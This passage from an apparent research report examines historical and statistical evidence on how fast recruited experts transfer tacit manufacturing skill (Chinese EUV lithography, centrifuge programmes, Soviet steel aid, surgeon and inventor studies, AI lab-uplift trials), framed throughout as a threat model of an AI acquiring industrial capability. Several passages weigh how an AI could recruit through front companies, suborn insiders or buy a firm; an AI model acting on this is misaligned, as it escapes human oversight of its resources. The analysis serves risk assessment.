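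The project got around some of these gaps by using parts made by other companies. It salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. This let the engineers work on the whole machine before China could make every part of it. But the supply of salvageable parts limits how many machines can be built this way.

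China is also trying to spread the skill more widely. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from lithography machines and reassemble them, earning a bonus when they succeed. Their employer has installed a camera above each desk to record the work, and Davidson and Hadshar imagined an AI using such recordings to direct workers and learn from them. Reuters' sources called the graduates' work key to the effort but gave no figures for how quickly the graduates improved.

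Secrecy probably slowed the learning. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the project, keeps its teams apart and unaware of each other's work, so an engineer who finds a fault may not know which other teams to warn. An AI that used a front company would have the same problem, though it could pass on the warnings itself if it understood both teams' work.

### What happened to the project in 2026

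The prototype had not printed a pattern on a silicon wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The light source also remained weak. A group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, against roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a different source with 90% Chinese components, but its output was only 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

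American officials suspected in 2026 that a genuine ASML machine might already be operating in China. If so, the engineers would have had much more to work from than salvaged parts. In *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports that the officials produced no public evidence. ASML replied that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved to China and run there without the company knowing.

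China has gone further with an older type of machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, took over whole engineering teams, not just scattered specialists, from two Chinese lithography firms. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, but Tom's Hardware reports that component delays limited the first year's output. ASML delivers about 130 comparable machines a year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the best-known Chinese design also uses Zeiss lenses. It quotes the analyst Lin Qingyuan, who described Huawei's role in the DUV effort as project management. Lin argued that a prototype achieves nothing by itself, because thousands of suppliers and customers have to move together.

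Forecasts for the EUV machine differ by about a decade. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low, Turner and Dean assumed that China would take as long as ASML did to get from a comparable prototype to large-scale commercial use, which was 12 to 14 years. For a prototype completed in 2025, that means 2037 to 2039. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a similar view from the bank UBS, which thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004. In November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, as 凤凰网 reported in *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He said that it was hard both to build a machine and to keep it running stably for years.

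Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. A prototype run with expert care could make a few chips in 2030, while factories might not have reliable machines until the late 2030s. The forecasters also have different interests. People inside a state project may be too optimistic about its schedule, and ASML benefits if customers and investors think its lead is safe.

It is hard to say how much of this time recruitment saved. China's timeline can't be compared directly with ASML's because they cover different stages of development. China took about six years from the start of its hiring drive to a prototype, while ASML took 18 years from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China also knew from the start which approach would work, whereas ASML had tried xenon as its light source before turning to tin. Hacking, state money and salvaged components helped as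 well. The recruits may have been essential to getting a prototype by 2025, but there is no evidence yet that they will halve the time to production.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC succeeded much faster with hired experts. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, joined SMIC in 2017 and brought other engineers with him. About two years later, SMIC began mass-producing a much more advanced generation of chips. Low and colleagues credit Liang and his engineers with turning the company into a global player. SMIC already had factories, customers, trained operators and imported ASML machines. It mainly lacked the know-how to make better chips with this equipment, which Liang's group could supply. The Shenzhen project also needed new optics, light sources and suppliers.

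### Two centrifuge programmes

Governments have also recruited specialists to build gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the Second World War the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on a centrifuge, 60 of them according to EPFL's reference entry on the resulting design. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, returned to the West in 1956. He went to the University of Virginia in 1958 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, rebuilt the machine there largely from memory. Officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission marvelled at how simple the machine was.

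This was partly a case of one person carrying a technology across the world in his head, and Zippe needed no more than about two years in Virginia. But his host was also very well prepared. The university had done pioneering work on centrifuges before the war. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) explains that the United States initially led in centrifuge design, then abandoned it during the Manhattan Project, its wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The Americans became interested again after their spies learned of Soviet progress. Zippe therefore arrived at a place that had relevant skills and equipment, and the government wanted to hear from him.

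His success also didn't lead to American production for a long time. The United States already had large plants that used another method, and the government ended its centrifuge programme in 1985 without having put a centrifuge plant into full operation. The obstacle by then was the lack of a sufficient reason to build one. An AI that knew exactly what it wanted would avoid this delay, but because the United States lacked that motivation, we can't tell from the American case how long a determined employer would have taken to reach production.

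Iraq started from a much weaker position. Soon after it began a secret centrifuge programme in the late 1980s, its leaders realised that Iraqi industry could not make the parts accurately enough. They wanted results quickly, so they looked for foreign help, as exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes. From 1988 they paid German specialists who had worked for a contractor on Western Europe's centrifuge project. The specialists brought documents and advice, and helped Iraq find suppliers. This was suborning in the sense used earlier, because the specialists had no right to sell the information.

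Iraq was testing a prototype by 1990, about three years after the programme began, but had not reached production when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort. Nobody knows how much longer it would have needed. The specialists clearly helped with the prototype, but Iraq could not build an industry as quickly as it had recruited experts, and it still depended on foreign suppliers for parts.

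### Small teams and good organisation

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks foreign experts matter less than these stories suggest. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic one without foreign assistance. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he put the staff needed by the 1960s at a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. The wartime American plant that used the older method employed about 12,000 people at its peak.

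Kemp's explanation is that the technology stayed much the same while countries' general abilities grew. Skills that were once rare became part of an ordinary engineering education, and better tools made precise work easier. According to MIT News, he concluded that present export controls would not have stopped past programmes. This suggests that an AI may not need rare insiders to copy an old technology. Competent engineers from the ordinary labour market might be enough if the AI supplied the codified knowledge.

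This argument is limited because Kemp's evidence shows that small teams could succeed, but not that they could do so quickly. Iraq's leaders were in a hurry, which is why they hired Germans. The argument also depends on the age of the technology. Centrifuges had existed for decades when many of these countries built them, whereas only one company has ever made a commercial EUV machine.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, gives a different reason not to expect too much from hired experts. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she compared the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, and also looked at smaller efforts in Iraq and South Africa and by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She found that how people worked together explained the results better than individual expertise did. Teams made progress when they stayed together for years, talked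 freely across specialities and had managers who understood the work. The Soviet programme had far more staff and money than most, but secrecy divided its institutes from one another and political interference disrupted them.

Covert programmes suffered most in her account. They had to split up their staff, limit what each person knew and sometimes move the work, so teams easily lost the knowledge they had built up. Managers also tended to choose people for loyalty rather than skill. All of this would apply to an AI that recruited through a front company or suborned insiders. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons, including scientists and money but also institutions that can manage a large construction project. Libya had the money and some of the equipment, but it never put the centrifuges it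 bought to use.

Kemp and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about how hard these programmes are, partly because they studied different technologies. Machines are more predictable than biological processes, which depend on living material that can behave differently from one laboratory to the next. But both give reasons to think that famous foreign specialists are less decisive than they appear. Kemp's account implies that the host could often have managed without them, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's implies that they can't save a badly run project.

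Her argument need not count against an AI that operates openly. Like her successful managers, such an AI could keep a team together by paying well, read every report and tell each group what the others had found. It might be better at these tasks than at judging a scraped surface, so its main contribution could be good organisation, with the recruits supplying the skill.

### Comparing the cases

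The dates in the table are approximate, and the years run from the start of recruitment or of the programme.

| Case | Who came | What the host already had | Years to prototype | Years to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser in Britain, from 1970 | Visitors and callers, with longer stays in a third of the transfers | Laser laboratories with standard equipment | Up to about 1.5 for the early successes | Not a goal |
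| Sapphire measurement in Glasgow, from 1998 | One Russian physicist, for two weeks in all | An experienced group with its own apparatus | 1 | Not a goal, but the group could repeat the result |
| SMIC's chips, from 2017 | Liang Mong Song and engineers he brought | Working factories and imported machines | Not known | About 2 |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen, from 2019 | Former ASML engineers | Research institutes, state money and salvaged parts | About 6 | None yet; forecasts for commercial use centre on the late 2030s |
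| Zippe at Virginia, from 1958 | One Austrian engineer | Earlier American research on centrifuges | 2 or less | None by 1985 |
| Iraq's centrifuges, from 1987 | German specialists | Money, but too little precision industry | About 3 | None when the programme ended in 1991 |

Recruits produced quick results where the host lacked little except their skill. Glasgow already had the apparatus, Virginia had the earlier research and SMIC had the factories. Where the host also lacked parts or suppliers, as in Iraq, recruits helped it build a prototype but had not brought it to production by the end of the available record. An AI starting with an empty workshop would be closer to Iraq's position than to SMIC's, unless it bought an existing company.

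An AI's knowledge, which none of the hosts had, might have changed some of the times. An AI in Glasgow could have picked out the pork fat and the short thread from Braginsky's book and tried them years earlier. In Shenzhen it might have designed better optics, but it would still have had to wait months for each mirror. The table also can't show how long the same hosts would have taken without recruits. The Glasgow group comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same people failed before the visits and succeeded after them.

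### The cases that nobody hears about

These examples are not a random sample of attempts to recruit know-how. People remember Samuel Slater's cotton mills and the German rocket team in America because they worked. A company that hires three specialists, makes no progress in two years and closes the project has no reason to tell anyone, and such failures rarely leave a product, a patent or a memoir.

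Some successes stay hidden too. The Shenzhen prototype had existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it, and the public knows about it only because a few people talked. A firm that gains a trade secret from a competitor's former employee will try not to draw attention to it. Court records include some of these cases, such as those of engineers poached by Chinese memory-chip firms, but only those that somebody noticed and a prosecutor could prove.

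The two omissions can cancel out, though only under one condition. Let *p* be the true share of recruitment projects that succeed, *a* the chance that the public hears of a success, and *b* the chance that it hears of a failure. The share of successes among the known cases is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the public hears of the same share of successes as of failures, the known cases give the right success rate even though many are missing. If 30% of projects succeed, and the public hears of 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, about 63% of the known cases will be successes. If secrecy hides most successes, so that the public hears of 10% of them and 30% of the failures, the figure falls to about 13%.

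The balance probably differs from field to field. Old industrial histories are likely to over-represent successes, while secret weapons programmes often become public when inspectors or defectors expose them, whether or not they were working. Announcements from current projects can also mislead. Experts told Jo that Chinese institutions publicise prototypes partly to attract funding, justify money already spent and persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. One recalled a Chinese lithography machine that attracted attention a few years earlier, and said he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

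Statistics on people who change employer avoid part of this problem, since they also count the moves that went badly.

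## Statistical studies of what people keep when they change employer

Economists and management researchers have followed thousands of analysts, surgeons, inventors and engineers who changed employer, lost a colleague or worked in several places at once. Few of these studies measure anything like the ability to build a machine, but they can estimate how much of a person's performance depends on the colleagues and equipment around them, which case studies can only suggest.

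### Moving alone and moving with colleagues

Analysts at investment banks study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Their work looks easy to take to a new employer, since they need little equipment and much of what they know is about other firms. *Transferable skills?* (Groysberg, 2011) describes a common belief that an outstanding professional could leave Goldman Sachs for Morgan Stanley across the street and do just as well from the first day.

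Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, tested this belief using data from 1988 to 1996 on star analysts, whom investors had ranked near the top of their field. Stars who changed banks did worse immediately and, on average, were still doing worse five years later. The decline was largest for those who moved alone and for those who joined a less capable bank. Stars who moved between equally capable banks recovered after two years. Those who took teammates with them or joined a more capable bank had no significant decline.

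Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because a bank is most likely to approach an analyst after an unusually good year, and more ordinary years tend to follow. But this doesn't explain why analysts who brought colleagues kept their rankings, unless banks hired whole teams only when the teams were especially strong. That is possible, because the analysts weren't randomly assigned to move alone or with colleagues. Investors' rankings also depend on visibility and personal contacts, which an analyst can lose in a move without becoming worse at analysis.

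Bankruptcy gives a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it forces people to leave whether or not a competitor wants them. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, followed American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on teamwork produced fewer patents afterwards, and those patents had less impact. Inventors who moved together became more productive. Inventors who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new firm, so the labour market often kept teams together without anyone planning it. But inventors still chose whether to stay with their colleagues, and the pairs that stayed together may have been the ones that already worked best together.

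### Which colleagues matter

Heart surgeons work with their hands, as fitters do, so they are a closer comparison than analysts. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied coronary bypass operations, in which a surgeon grafts on a piece of blood vessel to carry blood around a blockage. They had records of every such operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, which came to more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Many of the surgeons worked at several hospitals in the same year. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians mostly worked at only one, so a surgeon who went to another hospital kept his own skill but changed his team.

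This arrangement let Huckman and Pisano compare the same surgeon at two hospitals at nearly the same time. Most studies of job changes compare a person's work before and after a move, when the person may have improved or declined for other reasons. Huckman and Pisano measured how many patients died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients had been, and separated the effects of the surgeon, the hospital and the combination of the two. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly when he did more operations there, but not when he did more elsewhere.

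Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. One is familiarity: a surgeon who often operates at a hospital gets to know its staff and equipment, and experienced surgical teams can work with very little talk. The other is that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best anaesthetist. The summary of the version published in 2006, quoted in Healthcare Economist (2009), reports preliminary evidence for familiarity. An AI employer could give a new recruit the best available assistants on the first day, but the recruit would still need time to get to know them and the equipment.

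The finding about operations at other hospitals is weaker than it may sound. Pennsylvania's death rate for this operation was 3.9% in 1990 and 2.4% in 2000. If it was about 3% in between, the data contain roughly 1,140 deaths, or fewer than six for each surgeon. With so few deaths, practice at other hospitals could have helped somewhat without the effect showing up in the statistics. The surgeons were also fully competent everywhere they worked, though their patients died more often at some hospitals than at others.

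Later work supports the familiarity explanation. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used American Medicare claims for two heart procedures to examine how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience, a typical difference between teams, cut deaths within 30 days by 10–14%. If 5% of patients would otherwise have died, that would lower the share to 4.3–4.5%.

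The largest study of lost colleagues, *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018), linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. It matched each one to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. It then compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors to 13,350 people who had shared one with a living match. The two groups had been on similar paths before the deaths, so the later difference is good evidence of what losing a collaborator does.

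Eight years after the death, the surviving collaborators earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The gap grew over time, even though most pairs had produced only one patent together. The effect was larger for people who had collaborated longer, more recently or on a larger share of their work. Jaravel and colleagues found that the evidence fitted better with partners learning to work together over several projects than with some pairs suiting each other from the start. An employer therefore can't rebuild a broken partnership just by finding two compatible people.

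Most of the loss was in joint work. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% on average in the years after the death, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents that included the dead inventor. The survivors had kept most of their own ability but had not replaced their partner. A recruit who moves alone is in a better position, because they may still be able to consult their old partner.

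The same study also gives a rough idea of how large a team an employer would need to hire. When an inventor died at a firm with fewer than 2,000 employees, Jaravel and colleagues found no harm to inventors at the firm who had never shared a patent with him. These inventors did slightly better afterwards, perhaps because a promotion or a budget became available. This suggests that an employer who wants to preserve an inventor's performance needs the two or three people who worked with him most closely, but not the rest of the company. However, the surviving inventors still had their firm, which could hire a replacement, so the result doesn't show that an inventor would do well without a firm.

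### When the recruit's knowledge reaches the new employer

When new hires perform as well as they did before, their employer is using their skill but hasn't necessarily learned it. To see whether the employer learns anything, researchers often trace patent citations, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. If a firm hires an engineer from a competitor and its later patents cite that competitor more, some knowledge has probably moved with the engineer.

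*Learning-by-hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) applied this method to engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Recruits built on their former employers' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the new employer depended less on its own earlier technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already did, and when the engineer worked outside its main areas.

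These conditions seem to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm learns best about subjects close to what it already knows. Both could be true if related knowledge helps people understand a newcomer, but established habits discourage them from acting on what they learn. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research by Pham and co-authors along these lines. In a company whose ways of working fit together closely, staff may resist a new method, and the rest of the organisation continues to favour the old one. An AI with broad knowledge and no established ways of working would have the understanding without the habits, which is rare among human firms.

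Patent citations, however, are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because they record ideas that someone managed to write down and don't show whether the new employer could make the product. The engineers who move are also not typical. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of an inventor's work and the kind of know-how he had affected how likely he was to leave for another firm. This selection matters less here than in most research, because an AI would also choose its recruits. But the results describe people whom competitors thought worth hiring, so an AI that could attract only other engineers might learn less.

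### Soviet machinery with and without Soviet training

None of these studies shows how an employer would have done with the right equipment but no experts. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) estimates this for Chinese steelmaking by using an accident of history as a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control divide similar plants into groups much as a lottery would.

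In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of whole Soviet factories. The agreement included 304 steel plants, each of which was supposed to get the best Soviet machinery, with blueprints, and training from Soviet experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, taught supervisors quality control and how to manage workers, and showed technicians how to operate the new machines.

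Almost all the Soviet machinery and training arrived late. Soviet factories couldn't keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed finished equipment. Some of the machinery was so new that the experts first had to learn to use it, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. While they waited, the Chinese plants ran on old domestic equipment. Then relations between the two governments broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By that time 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither.

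Three plants show how chance could decide the outcome. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each due to get a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviet side shipped the furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 and had to go home before visiting Tangshan. An American specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s described systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

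The comparison would be misleading if the government had steered the Soviet help towards the most promising plants. Giorcelli and Li argue that this would have been very difficult, because each plant copied a particular Soviet one and the experts had learned to operate particular machines. They also found from the records that, before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity, staff and access to raw materials, and that their output had been changing at similar rates for five years.

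To separate the effect of machinery from that of training, Giorcelli and Li estimated an equation of this form:

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × *M* + γ(τ) × *K* + error.

τ is the number of years since the plant received its transfer or was due to receive it. *M* is 1 for the 189 plants that got Soviet machinery and 0 for the others. *K* is 1 for the 98 plants that also got training. The plant effect removes lasting differences between plants, and the year effect removes changes that affected all plants in the same year. β(τ) is then the gain from machinery alone after τ years, and γ(τ) is the further gain from training.

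For the first two years, plants with only machinery did not produce significantly more than plants with neither machinery nor training. Their advantage then grew to 12% in the seventh year, shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants with both machinery and training were already 7.9% ahead of the machinery-only group after two years, 19.1% ahead after 20 years and 48.7% ahead after 40.

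The trained plants used about the same number of workers and the same quantities of coke and iron, but wasted less. Soviet experts had introduced systematic sampling that cut the time needed to check the composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while still making it. The trained plants also did more preventive maintenance and had fewer breakdowns. Later they developed a newer steelmaking process themselves and replaced the Soviet machines when they became obsolete. They also opened schools for technicians, so the plants kept the skills after the experts had left and the machines had been replaced.

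The first years are more informative about how fast recruitment works than the 48.7%, which took four decades to build up. The trained plants gained about 8% within two years, and the untrained ones took between two and seven years to gain as much from their machinery. Training therefore brought this improvement forward by a few years at most. Some of the early gain may also have come from the experts being there in person, whereas any gain after 1960 had to come from what the Chinese staff had learned.

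No plants received training without machinery, so the study can't show what experts achieve with poor equipment, a situation closer to that of specialists whom an AI hires into an empty workshop. All 304 plants were also already making steel, so the study can't show how long they would have taken to start production without the training. Managers in China's planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, although Giorcelli and Li argue that after the quarrel any false reporting would more likely have hidden Soviet success. Customers' records also show that they rejected less of the trained plants' steel, which suggests the gains were real.

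An AI might also need this training less than the Chinese plants did. Much of what the Soviet experts taught was codified knowledge, such as statistics, chemistry, maintenance schedules and sampling procedures. In 1957 fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. An AI would already know the textbook material and could teach it to every worker. It would still lack what the Soviet experts themselves had to learn at the furnace before they could go to China.

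### Five thousand recruits in the forests of Karelia

*The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) describes a case in which foreign recruits had a much larger and faster effect. From 1931 to 1933, the government of Karelia, a forested Soviet region on the Finnish border, recruited more than 5,000 loggers, mechanics, drivers and other workers from the Finnish communities of the United States and Canada, many of whom had lost their jobs in the Depression. They came on two-year contracts, and many brought saws, axes, trucks and tractors.

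Markevich and Santavirta collected the accounts of 384 logging and wood-processing enterprises in Karelia and a neighbouring region that received no North American recruits. Before the recruits came, output per worker had been changing at a similar rate in enterprises near where they would settle and in those farther away. Afterwards it rose by about 60% more in the enterprises near the settlements. The gap was already visible in 1933 and lasted until the data end in 1938, by which time many of the recruits had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges.

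The foreigners made up at most 8% of the industry's workforce, so their own faster work can't account for the increase. They had also taught other people, in courses such as one with about 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice. About 500 students had completed such training by the end of 1935. The recruits also got existing machines working. Some logging camps had owned tractors before 1931 but had too few mechanics and drivers to use them, so the loggers had kept using horses.

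This is the most encouraging evidence for a hiring strategy in any of the studies, since it shows a large improvement across an industry in two or three years. But the improvement was easier to achieve because Karelian forestry had been very unproductive, the techniques were simple by the standards of machine tools, and the recruits brought equipment, whose effect Markevich and Santavirta can't separate from that of their skill. When they included all industries, not only wood, they no longer found a clear improvement. Other industries may even have suffered a brief loss as the newcomers took scarce food and housing.

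The benefit was also larger in districts where more people could read. In a district with average literacy but nobody who spoke Finnish or a related language, the estimated effect was close to zero. An AI could do a lot to reduce the language barrier by translating for every recruit and trainee at once. This would have helped in Karelia and also in China, where the Soviet experts had to wait for their translators.

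### What moving would cost an AI's recruits

A decline that lasts five years may sound like a serious objection to hiring, but its effect on a project can be small. Suppose a recruit's output falls by a share *d* and then recovers evenly over *T* years. The total loss, in years of that person's normal work, is

*d* × *T* / 2.

If a recruit's output falls by 20%, a figure assumed for illustration, and recovers over five years, the recruit loses half a year's work in total. If recovery takes two years, as it did for analysts who moved between equal banks, the loss is about ten weeks. At the lowest point, a job that used to take four months takes five. An AI should readily accept that loss if the alternative is to wait ten years for a novice to master scraping.

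A better objection is that recruits' performance depends on the employer they join. Analysts' performance fell most when they moved to a weaker bank and didn't fall significantly when they moved to a better one. A new workshop would give recruits less support than any bank in the data. If the same pattern holds in manufacturing, an AI would do much better to buy a good machine-tool company and add specialists to it than to hire the same specialists for a new workshop.

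The studies of analysts and of inventors from bankrupt firms suggest that hiring colleagues together could remove most, and perhaps all, of the loss that comes from moving. The group need not be large. A fitter might need only the machinist who prepared his castings and the inspector who measured the finished surfaces. Even a small group takes more effort to recruit than one person, because everyone has to agree to move at about the same time. The members may also work for different companies, since the foundry is usually a separate business. SMIC recruited Liang Mong Song's group together, whereas the Shenzhen lithography project got ASML's engineers but not its suppliers.

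An AI could also replace some of what colleagues provide. Part of a surgeon's familiarity with a hospital is knowing where things are, who is good at what and how each person likes to work. An AI that observed a workshop could learn such facts quickly and tell newcomers what they needed to know. It would be less useful where people coordinate by touch and timing. Two fitters lowering a heavy casting onto a slideway can't wait for spoken instructions, and they get better at this by doing it together.

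It isn't clear whether machinists lose more or less than analysts when they move. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that skilled craftspeople such as hairdressers and chefs can take their expertise with them. A fitter's manual skill is just as portable, and unlike an analyst, he doesn't depend on clients' votes in a poll. But surgeons also rely on manual skill, and their patients did better at hospitals where they operated often. A fitter probably falls somewhere between a hairdresser and a surgeon. He works more slowly than a surgeon and can stop to measure, so an unfamiliar assistant would usually slow him down rather than ruin the job.

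A more basic difference is that the analysts, surgeons and inventors went to places where the work was already under way, whereas an AI's first employees would not. The studies measure how well people did that work after they moved. A surgeon with an unfamiliar team still completes the operation, and an analyst without his old colleagues still writes reports. But a fitter who is hired before the castings arrive can't use his skill at scraping them, even if he has kept all of it.

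## Trials of AI guiding people through laboratory work

An AI that couldn't find enough experienced people might hire inexperienced ones and tell them what to do. Novices are plentiful and don't have to be hired away from competitors, so recruitment would hardly slow the AI down if its guidance could replace most hands-on skill. Several research groups have tested this by giving people with almost no laboratory experience an AI system to consult and comparing them with people who had only the internet. Researchers call the difference in performance "uplift".

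Nearly all of these trials are in biology, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. Participants in the laboratory trials worked with low-risk materials. The trials' results are also relevant to the broader question of how skilled an AI's recruits would need to be.

### Eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

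Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what a finished product had to be like but not how to make it, and gave no technical help. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The three core tasks, out of five in the trial, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that biologists use as a research tool. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

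So few people finished that this result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

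Forecasters also overestimated both how much the AI would help and how well novices would do without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without.

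The separate tasks give more information, because more people completed them. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reported these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |

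AI helped most clearly with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

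Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and biologists usually learn both from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet, and no AI, taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. Evidently, some tacit knowledge can be acquired much faster than people tend to think.

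An employer also doesn't need every novice to succeed. It can start many people on a task and keep the ones who turn out to be good at it. If a share *p* of novices can learn a task in the time available, the chance that at least one of *n* novices will learn it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one novice in ten can learn the task, an employer who hires thirty has about a 96% chance of finding at least one who can do it. Most firms would hesitate to pay the other 27 or so, but an AI with plenty of money and little time might not. It could also give different tasks to different people, whereas the trial required one person to do everything. But some of those who succeeded would only have been lucky, and a production line needs people who can repeat the result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings on weapons programmes also suggest that getting such people to work as a team is a separate problem.

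The laboratory gave the novices a large head start. Hong and colleagues did not test buying materials or setting up equipment, so the trial can't show how novices would manage if they had to set up a laboratory themselves.

### Bad advice and missing skill

Many readers took the low success rates as proof that novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide, but the chatbots may also have given them bad advice. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the DNA task based on the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They concentrated on two decisions that participants had to make before the manual work: which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them.

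Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right pieces. But many of the 56 also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used those at the bench. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded. That is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, and the lower rate had made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

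Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, since people who made the right choices may also have been more careful workers. If all 60 had matched that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice the actual number, so wrong decisions were a serious obstacle. Missing skill was also a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed or ran out of time.

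Better models can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. People who lack laboratory skills still need practice, though good advice can reduce the number of wasted attempts.

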